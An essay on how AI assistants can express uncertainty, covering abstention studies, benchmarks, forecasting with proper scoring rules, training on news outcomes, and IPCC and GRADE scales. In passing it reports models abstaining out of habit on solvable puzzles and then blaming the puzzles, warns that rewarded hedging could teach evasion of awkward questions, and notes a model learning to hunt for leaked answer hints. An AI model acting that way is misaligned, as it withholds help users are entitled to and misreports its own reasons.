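Even on questions with an answer key, the rule helps only if models act on it. Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four lost more points than they gained, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

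Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied what drives this behaviour in small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The study tested 12 versions of four models, from different stages of their training, on factual questions that all had answers. Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

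| Threshold stated | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line changed how often models abstained much more than the threshold did, which had almost no effect. Without the line, models even abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. A model that abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but the same pattern held in several other models that abstained on only about half.

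The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So most of them weren't applying the rule even when they were given the probability.

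Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. Its abstentions are therefore hard to call a judgement about its own knowledge. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, as the four that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly did. Still, a high rate of abstention is poor evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

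*I-CALM*, by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), found a similar sensitivity to wording and a partial remedy. Zong and colleagues first told models simply to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. To check whether the models were abstaining on the right questions, they had them give a best guess after each abstention. GPT-5 mini had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

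Their remedy was a longer prompt. In it, they asked the model to state its confidence, listed a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and told it that a right answer would score 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering scores better than "I don't know" when *p* is above 0.7. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It gave 81% of the answers it would have got right and withheld 64% of those it would have got wrong.

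For GPT-5 mini, the longer prompt did slightly worse than a simpler method, which kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence. Averaged over three models, the longer prompt did better. So models can abstain more selectively, at least where someone can check which of their answers are right.

A developer can also leave the decision to a separate program, which estimates how likely each of the model's answers is to be right and blocks those below a cut-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows how to choose the cut-off so that the error rate among the answers users receive stays below a chosen limit, with high probability. The method uses questions with known answers to measure the error rate among answers that pass the cut-off, then adds a margin for chance. If 50 out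 of 1,000 passing answers are wrong, the simpler of the paper's two formulas gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 9%, provided the cut-off was fixed in advance.

This is the best version of the single rule, but it depends on an answer key more openly than any other version. Its guarantee also holds only if future questions resemble those in the set. Moon tuned a similar program, without the guarantee, on general trivia and then applied it to more obscure questions. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than always abstaining. A set of past forecasts could serve as a key if the future were enough like the past, but nobody could put together a set for the question about meat.

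### Abstaining out of habit

Some of a model's abstentions may come from habit more than from doubt if a short phrase in the prompt can make it abstain on nearly everything. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles in which a model had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false, given some premises. Every puzzle had a definite answer. A 2026 revision tests the commercial models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

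Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for about a third of the puzzles. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The extra option had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers.

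Ling and colleagues then repeated the puzzles for which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. They present the result, about 66% correct, as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing would get 50%. A model that had solved a third of these puzzles and guessed the rest would score about 66%. With a penalty of 3 for mistakes, the standard rule is to abstain at 66%. The models had no reason to apply such a penalty here, but they had some basis for doubt.

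The models' written reasoning is better evidence of habit. When models chose "Unknown", a separate program judged that their reasoning had already reached the correct answer in 41% of cases. The effect was also concentrated in smaller models. In the Gemma family, training to follow instructions made small models much more likely to choose "Unknown" but had little effect on the largest ones.

Ling and colleagues suggest that models may confuse the reasons for abstaining because training rewards the same response for each. Some training problems may have no answer, while others are too hard for the model. Abstaining earns the same reward in both cases, so nothing teaches the model to tell them apart. Ling and colleagues didn't test this by changing the training, but it would fit another of their results. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed it to the puzzle at least 94.6%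 of the time, although every puzzle was solvable.

### What a broad test of abstention counts

*AbstentionBench* (2025) applies one standard of abstention to many kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and sorts them into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It tested 20 models, mostly by measuring how often they abstained when they should have.

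Its best-known result is that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason longer made it more accurate on questions with answers, but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse.

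These models are well behind current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem is also not inevitable, since GPT-5 mini did well on reasoning tasks in UA-Bench.

A more lasting question is what the test counts as abstaining. A language model acts as the judge, and its instructions accept much more than "I don't know". A reply can count if it asks for clarification, answers only part of the question, sets out several perspectives, or gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer. Three replies to the question about the central bank would probably all pass:

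- "I don't know."
- "I can't predict the future, and you should consult a financial adviser."
- "There's about a 30% chance, though Thursday's inflation figures could change that."

Only the last is much use to the person asking. A developer could train a model to replace such forecasts with stock disclaimers without lowering its score.

The test gives the same label, "should abstain", to moral dilemmas it treats as ambiguous, controversial questions and questions about the future. A careful argument for one side of a dilemma would therefore fail if it came without a caveat, while "that's subjective" would pass. A flat "no" to a question about whether rates will be cut would also fail, even if almost no economist expects a cut.

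The broad definition does make sense for some of the test. In one question, a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The assistant might ask for the weight, explain the calculation or say that it can't tell, any of which is much better than inventing a dose. *AbstentionBench* is good at showing whether a model detects that something prevents a direct answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify what that is or says anything useful about it.

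### The case for one rule anyway

Still, one good reason to want a single rule is that it gives users a clear signal. Some readers may only want to know whether to rely on a reply, and "I don't know" is enough to tell them. Separate replies for ignorance, chance, disputed evidence and moral doubt take more effort to understand, and many people may take them all to mean "not sure".

That is a good argument for keeping replies short and putting the important part first, but a weaker one for using the same words every time. "I don't know" doesn't help a user decide what to do next. "I couldn't find it, but the town hall will have it" and "Nobody will know until Thursday" are about as easy to read, and the user can act on both.

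The objection that models sort questions badly is harder to answer. A false explanation can be worse than none, because a user who is wrongly told that nobody knows something may stop looking, whereas a plain "I don't know" leaves open that somebody does. Ling and colleagues' models would have misled people this way, by attributing their failures to puzzles that had solutions.

But the single rule also requires models to estimate their chance of being right and act on the estimate, which they do badly. And an assistant can often avoid classifying the question by reporting what it did, such as "I searched for trials in people over 80 and found none," instead of claiming that no evidence exists. That report remains accurate even if the assistant missed a trial, and the user can judge how thorough the search was. When the assistant can't tell why it is unsure, a plain "I don't know" is probably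 the best reply.

If developers reward a model for saying "experts disagree" or "it depends on your values", it may also learn to use those answers to evade difficult or awkward questions. It could call the evidence on vaccines and autism contested, or treat a factual question about crime as a matter of opinion. If the model had only one way to abstain, developers would have only one number to monitor for this kind of evasion.

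The risk is real, but a single category doesn't remove it. Llama 3 8B could abstain only by saying "I don't know", and it did so on 99.8% of the questions. More specific replies can be harder to abuse, as long as each includes something to check. An assistant that says experts disagree should have to say who disagrees and over what. If it gives a probability, someone can score that probability later. If it says the answer depends on the user's values, it should name the values and show how they change the answer. Developers who reward these replies when that content is missing will still get evasion.

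The single rule's clearest advantage is in marking. Anyone with an answer key can apply it, and two people who do so will nearly always get the same score. Judging whether an assistant has described a dispute fairly takes longer and leaves more room for argument. This is a reason to keep the threshold for questions with a key, but not to mark other questions as though they had one.

### One shared flag, then specific content

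A compromise would be to split the decision in two. The assistant would first apply one rule to every question to decide whether to flag uncertainty. If it did, it would add whatever suits the case, such as a probability, a summary of the evidence or a clarifying question. A developer could train the flag on many kinds of question at once and measure it with a test like *AbstentionBench*. An assistant that raised the flag but misjudged the kind of uncertainty would still have warned the user.

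The weak point is the rule for raising the flag. If the assistant raises it whenever its probability of being right falls below a threshold, all the earlier problems return. A 50% forecast would get a warning because neither "yes" nor "no" is likely enough, although the user can already see from the number how uncertain the outcome is. Nearly every forecast and most moral questions would need a flag, and users would soon learn to ignore it. The flag also applies to the whole reply, which doesn't suit a question like the one about the 80-year-old's operation, where the assistant may be confident about the complication rate but unsure how well he will walk afterwards.

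A better test for the flag would be whether someone who took a statement as settled would be misled. The assistant would apply it to each claim in a reply. A guessed birthday needs a flag, and so does "Social media harms teenagers" if good studies conflict. "There's a 50% chance of a cut" doesn't need one if the forecast is well founded, because taking it at face value misleads nobody. For claims with an answer key, this test would give much the same results as the threshold, since a statement with a high chance of being wrong will often mislead.

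Training also has to reward the second step. If a model is rewarded for the flag alone, it may not learn what should follow, and may pick up the habit that Ling and colleagues describe. A developer could give credit for a flag only if the reply also says what is uncertain and, where possible, what the user could do about it. For the dog owner, "How much does she weigh?" would get full credit and "I'm not certain" none.

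This wouldn't make the question about meat easy. Someone who thinks eating meat is plainly wrong will see a flag on that claim as itself misleading, because it makes a settled matter look open, and someone who thinks eating meat is plainly acceptable will object to a flag on the opposite claim for the same reason. A developer can't decide between them without some view of what it means to be unsure about a moral question.

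## Forecasts: what to say, and how to train and score it

People can usefully answer a question about the future before the outcome is known. Someone who gives a rate cut a 30% chance, for example, has already answered the question. Adding "but I don't know" would tell the listener nothing new, since anyone who gives a 30% chance is already saying they're unsure.

An assistant can still be unsure how well supported its 30% forecast is. It may have read everything published about the central bank, or only one headline. In a forecast, "I don't know" therefore has the narrower meaning that the number is based on little evidence and that new evidence would probably change it a lot.

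### Two forecasts of 50%

Suppose an assistant gives a 50% chance to heads on the next toss of a fair coin, and a 50% chance to the challenger in a two-way election it has never read about. No research would change the coin forecast, but a single opinion poll could move the election forecast to 80% or 20%.

The assistant can't know in advance which way the poll will move its forecast. If it thought the poll was more likely to move it to 80%, its forecast should already be above 50%. In general, a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the assistant might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So when an assistant says its forecast rests on little evidence, it tells the user how far the number may move, but not in which direction.

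The difference matters only to someone who has time to wait for new evidence, as with the heart scan before the operation. A good reply about the election would therefore be: "About 50%, but only because I know nothing about either candidate. One good poll could move me to 80% or 20%."

Occasionally an assistant knows too little to give a useful probability. If it knows only that an election has two candidates, it might give each a 50% chance, and with eight candidates it might give each 12.5%. If it doesn't know how many candidates there are, any probability it gives is mostly a guess at that number. It should then say "I don't know", unless it can look the number up. Such cases are rare, because an assistant usually knows something relevant, such as how often sitting presidents win re-election.

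### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts also have to report both how likely something is and how good their grounds are. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. The directive provides two sets of words for likelihood and ties both to ranges of probability. The Director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

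| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts can separately state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which depends on their reasoning and the quantity and quality of their source material. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader told "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may conclude that there is almost no chance of an attack, when "unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 45%.

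ODNI also wants analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change their judgement. It tells them not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An assistant that replies that it can't predict the future is avoiding judgement in this way.

These rules haven't worked very well. The National Intelligence University (2024), drawing on evidence up to 2019, found that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level and that senior readers had trouble understanding what the levels meant. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. A developer who tells an assistant to add "low", "moderate" or "high confidence" to every forecast should expect the same problems.

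Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. In the National Intelligence University's invented examples, analysts could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this, but it would make no sense for them to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence.

The averaging rule explains the difference. If an assistant forecasts 95%, the chance that later evidence will bring the forecast down to 50% or below can be at most one in ten. If the chance were any higher, the average of its possible later forecasts would be below 95%, even if all the others were 100%. The rule sets no such limit on a 50% forecast, which could end up anywhere. So a warning about weak evidence is most useful when the probability is in the middle of the range. An assistant whose 95%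 rests on one headline should lower the number instead of adding a warning.

Assistants should copy the separation but state their evidence instead of using a label. "I'm going on one poll from March" is about as quick to read as "low confidence", and it lets the user judge how much to trust the poll.

### What to put in the answer

A probability is hard to use on its own. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, so he stands to gain if people find forecasts useful, but his point is sound.

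Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives its own AI forecasters a prompt that is a reasonable starting point. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Most of a good answer can come from these notes, though the user doesn't need to see all of them.

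Asked whether the central bank will cut its rate at its next meeting, an evasive assistant might reply:

> "I can't predict the future. Interest rates depend on many factors, including inflation, employment and global events, so you may wish to consult a financial adviser."

Every word of that is true, and it would be just as true of any central bank in any year. A better reply, with invented figures, would be:

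> "I think there's about a 30% chance that the bank will cut rates on the 17th. It has cut at roughly a quarter of its meetings over the past ten years. I've gone a little higher because inflation has fallen for three months, but only a little because the governor said last week that she was in no hurry. New inflation figures come out on Thursday. If inflation is below 2%, I'd go up to about 50%. Otherwise I'd go down to about 20%."

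The reply starts with the number and the date, for users who will read no further. It then gives a base rate, which is how often such things have happened before. The assistant should choose the base rate carefully, because central banks often cut interest rates several times in a row. If this one cut at its last meeting, the assistant should ask how often a cut has followed a cut.

The figures for Thursday are useful to someone who can wait until Friday to choose a mortgage. They also let the user check the assistant's reasoning. If the probability of a cut will be 50% with inflation below 2% and 20% otherwise, a forecast of 30% now is consistent only if the assistant gives low inflation a one-in-three chance. A user who thinks low inflation is more likely than that can calculate a higher probability of a cut.

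For a yes-or-no event, a single probability with a sentence about what would change it is clearer than a range such as "20% to 40%", which some assistants might prefer. The range could mean that the assistant expects its forecast to stay between those limits, or only that it doesn't want to commit itself, and nobody can score it without first turning it into a single number. Ranges do suit quantities. For example, "There's an 80% chance that the rate will be between 1.5% and 2.5% a year from now" is a forecast that can be checked.

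### Why honest probabilities score best

To train or test forecasts like these, a developer needs a score that a model can't improve by misreporting what it believes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

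*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), which is the uncertainty in the event itself. The other part, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore to report exactly what one believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some scores look sensible but are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30. A model trained on this score would learn to forecast with unwarranted certainty.

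The log score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above 0, and scores closer to 0 are better. The table compares the two scores for an event with a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
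| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |

If the true probability of an event is 0.7, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score, because both are off by 0.2. Under the log score, the overconfident forecast does worse, and the gap widens quickly towards the extremes. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9. The log score goes from −2.3 for 0.9 to −4.6 for 0.99, and would be minus infinity for a claim of complete certainty. A developer whose users will act on "almost certain" has some reason to prefer the log score.

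Neither rule rewards an assistant for admitting that its number is based on little evidence. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 for both the coin and the unfamiliar election, with or without the warning. Training on these scores can improve the number, but the rest of the answer has to be trained and checked some other way.

### Training on outcomes

Developers train forecasters by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Getting enough questions with known outcomes is difficult. Waiting for events to happen would take too long, so developers mostly ask about events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to have read about.

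For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model read about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 and write up to three forecasting questions from each. Every question came with background, a short answer from the article, and rules for judging whether a forecast was right. One question of this type is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with parliament's official announcement as the deciding source.

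Another model rejected 60% of the questions, usually because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Further filtering left about 52,000 of the original 745,000, which make up a training set called OpenForesight.

The next step is to keep the model from seeing information from after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The model may have learned the outcome from its original training text, or the documents it receives with the question may contain later information. Search engines don't reliably exclude such information even with a date filter, because websites update old articles and later events can affect which results come first. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, and showed the model nothing from the last month before the outcome.

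The questions also leaked answers, with more than 40% of those that survived selection containing the answer in their own text. Chandak and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite or reject these questions, then searched for leaks it had missed. When they skipped this step, training made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

With the questions ready, the model makes several forecasts for each one, reasoning afresh each time. Suppose it gives an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is 0.30. Training then makes the reasoning behind 0.6 and 0.8 more likely, and the reasoning behind 0.2 and 0.4 less likely.

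This may be the wrong lesson from that one question, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. But on other questions with similar evidence the event won't happen, and training will lower the forecasts again. Over thousands of questions, these adjustments balance when the stated probabilities match how often such events occur. The method therefore needs many questions, and it can't show whether a particular forecast was right.

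In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to yes-or-no questions and took particular care over what information each model received. The model being trained received only news from before a cut-off date. A separate model, which they kept unchanged, looked up what had happened without access to the forecasts. They discarded any event whose outcome this model couldn't establish with confidence, and used the log score to reward the forecasts.

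They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Before training, its Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Training brought the score down to 0.179, better than the 0.211 of a model seven times its size. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 22 percentage points to 10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model hardly helped.

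### Choosing the reward

All proper scoring rules have the same ideal answer. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice between them still matters in training. The study trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, each with a different rule, and tested them on 965 questions they hadn't seen. The table shows the untrained model and three of the five versions. "Beta(8,8)" is a rule that reacts mainly to differences near 50%. The last column shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

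| Trained with | Brier score | Calibration error | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 11.0 points | 72% |
| Log score | 0.165 | 4.3 points | 74% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 points | 75% |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.173 | 9.5 points | 74% |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by about 0.02, and the versions trained with the log and Brier scores by about 0.04.

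The log and Brier versions reached almost the same score. By the paper's estimates, the Brier version made better use of relevant information, while the log version's forecasts contained less random variation. An assistant usually gives each user only one forecast, so random variation can't be averaged out. This matters a good deal and makes the log score look slightly preferable. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and one set of questions, and most versions were trained only once. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training three times, the small differences in overall performance were unstable, but the difference in how the two versions erred remained.

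Under the log score, a single confident mistake could bring an unlimited penalty, so Turtel and colleagues keep every probability between 0.001 and 0.999 in both papers. As a result, the training doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event.

For questions that ask "who" or "which", the choice of reward can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should give its best guess. In OpenForesight, the model gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is correct. Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with *q* near zero.

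If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* honestly, its expected score is *p*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" earns 0. The guess scores higher, but by too little to have much effect on training.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a full point for a correct answer. The same guess then earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still scores best by reporting its probability honestly. Rewarding only correct answers made the model so overconfident that it would have scored higher by giving every answer a probability of zero.

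This matters to users as well as developers. Someone who asks who Ukraine's next prime minister will be learns nothing from "Unknown", whereas "My best guess is Yulia Svyrydenko, but I'd only give it 10%" gives them a name to look into. A careful assistant wouldn't say "probably" here, because 10% is too low.

### AI forecasters against skilled humans

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters, so an assistant that says it can't predict the future may no longer be describing its abilities fairly.

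The most direct comparison comes from tournaments in which Metaculus gives AI systems and ten professional forecasters the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best AI systems and compared them with the professionals' on 99 questions. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap small enough that luck could easily explain it. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

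The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. One system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement than questions about share prices or economic statistics. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison involves a statistical adjustment.

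*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already described a system that matched superforecasters on the same test. But that system answered questions whose outcomes were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that later information had leaked into 1.65% of the system's search results. The 2026 tournaments are better evidence because nobody knew the outcomes when the systems made their forecasts.

The main critic of ForecastBench is Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the result. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the outcomes known so far are mostly short-term and skew towards questions with plenty of data. It also repeats a finding by ForecastBench's own researchers that some models copy market prices. When GPT-4.5 received prediction-market forecasts along with the questions, its answers had a correlation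 of 0.994 with those forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US Federal Reserve decisions as well as the market did. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market information.

Copying market forecasts makes a model's own skill hard to measure, but it is much less of a problem for someone making a decision about their mortgage. If the market is usually right, an assistant should use its forecast and say so. Otherwise, a user who sees 30% on a betting site and then hears 30% from the assistant may think that two independent sources agree. The assistant could say, "Markets put it at about 30%, and I've no reason to disagree."

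These results come from specialised systems, many of which run several searches and combine forecasts from multiple models. An ordinary assistant answering in a few seconds will often do worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals. But even an average forecaster does better to give its number and briefly explain how it got there than to withhold it.

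### Where outcomes run out

Training on outcomes works only when the outcomes arrive soon enough. The questions in the comparison of scoring rules were 7 to 90 days from being settled, and those in *Future-as-Label* were at most several weeks away. But people also ask assistants whether a degree will still be worth having in ten years, or whether their town will flood by 2060. What a model learns from short forecasts may improve its long ones, but by the time a developer could check, nobody would still be using the model. For these questions, developers can instead use methods that don't need an outcome, such as checking whether a model's related forecasts are consistent with each other.

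Questions about rare events resolve quickly, but the events seldom happen. In 965 questions about events that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, about one will happen. A model that gave each event a 1% chance would overstate the risk tenfold, yet its expected Brier score would be only 0.00008 worse than if it had given the correct chance. That error matters a great deal to someone asking about a reactor accident or a bank failure. For these questions, an assistant should rely on long-run records where they exist and say how few cases they contain.

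Users ask vague questions, which a training set has to exclude. One of Turtel and colleagues' example questions is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. Its rules require a written agreement signed by both governments, and exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses in the fighting. A user is more likely to ask "Will the war be over by spring?" To forecast that, an assistant has to decide what "over" means and tell the user what it decided, and a model trained only on precise questions gets no practice at either. Good Judgment reports that when its staff had AI systems write forecasting questions, the systems left the rules ambiguous and sometimes relied on data that doesn't exist.

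The training also doesn't score the explanation. In all of these experiments the reward depended only on the answer and the probability, so a model could score well with a made-up base rate. Developers can check part of the explanation afterwards. If an assistant says that low inflation on Thursday would move its forecast to 50%, a developer can wait for Thursday's figures and, if inflation is low, give them to a fresh copy of the model and see whether it forecasts 50%. This would also test whether an assistant can identify which of its forecasts rest on little evidence, since those should change most.

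There is some evidence that a model that learns calibration from forecasts also becomes better calibrated on other questions. Chandak and colleagues found that their training improved calibration on SimpleQA and on two sets of difficult exam questions, none of which involve the future. They suggest using the improved probabilities to decide when to abstain, for instance by replacing an answer with "I do not know" when its probability is below 0.1.

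But the benefit was uneven even among forecasts. Training only on "who" and "which" questions didn't improve the model's performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues had to add some of those to the training. All the other tests had answer keys, too. If a model trained this way said there was a 70% chance that social media harms the average teenager's mental health, its good record on interest rates would be only weak evidence that the 70% means anything.

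## Disputed empirical questions: reporting evidence and disagreement

Until better studies settle whether social media harms teenagers, an assistant can only describe the evidence and how informed people interpret it. It should say more than "experts disagree", because people use that phrase in four situations that call for different replies.

| Situation | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
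| Little evidence | Does an app that came out last week harm teenagers? | That nobody has studied it, and what the closest studies suggest |
| Conflicting evidence | Does social media harm the average teenager's mental health? | What the different studies found, and why they might differ |
| A real split among experts | Did hunting or a changing climate kill off the mammoths? | The main views, how common each is, and the point they turn on |
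| A public dispute over a settled matter | Do vaccines cause autism? | The settled answer, stated plainly, with the main reason for it |

Conflicting evidence is easy to confuse with a split among experts. When studies conflict, the experts may all agree that nobody can tell yet. When experts are split, they look at much the same evidence and are fairly sure of different answers. Asked for a probability, most experts would say something near 50% in the first case. In the second case, half might say 90% and the other half 10%. The average is about 50% both times, so an assistant that reports only the average hides the difference.

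Some questions fit more than one row. For example, studies of social media have produced conflicting results, and some of the researchers who know those studies best are also sure of opposite conclusions.

### The IPCC's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has to describe hundreds of findings in very different states. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a procedure for doing so, and the IPCC used it again in its Sixth Assessment. It has four steps:

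1. The authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate the agreement about it as low, medium or high.
3. If the evidence and agreement are good enough, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If both are poor, they report the two ratings and stop there.
4. If they can also work out a probability, from statistics, models or expert judgement, they may state a likelihood.

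No formula converts the ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence rating. Two teams could assign different levels of confidence to "medium evidence, high agreement", although confidence should generally rise as either rating does. Each team therefore has to write what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, which explains how it judged the evidence. An assistant could do the same by explaining its reasons if a user asks.

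On one scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a lower range, so an assistant that uses either scale should give the number too.

The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence more strictly than the intelligence agencies do. It tells authors to state a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and never to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. This rule is stricter than the advice for forecasts, where an assistant could give a number and warn that it rested on little evidence. The stricter rule makes sense for scientific findings, because people quote them for years and tend to drop the warning.

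Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow authors to state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. An assistant needs that option for the last row of the table. The IPCC can leave out most findings in which it has low confidence, but an assistant lacks that freedom because a user may ask about them.

### GRADE's ratings

Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, uses it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so a drug might have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and very low-certainty evidence that it prolongs life.

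Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what people do, starts at "low". The reviewers then look for five problems and can take off one or two levels for each:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws that could distort their results.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
- **Indirectness:** they covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
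- **Imprecision:** they were too small to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results may never have appeared.

Reviewers can also raise a rating. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons to do so: a large effect, a larger effect at higher doses, and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

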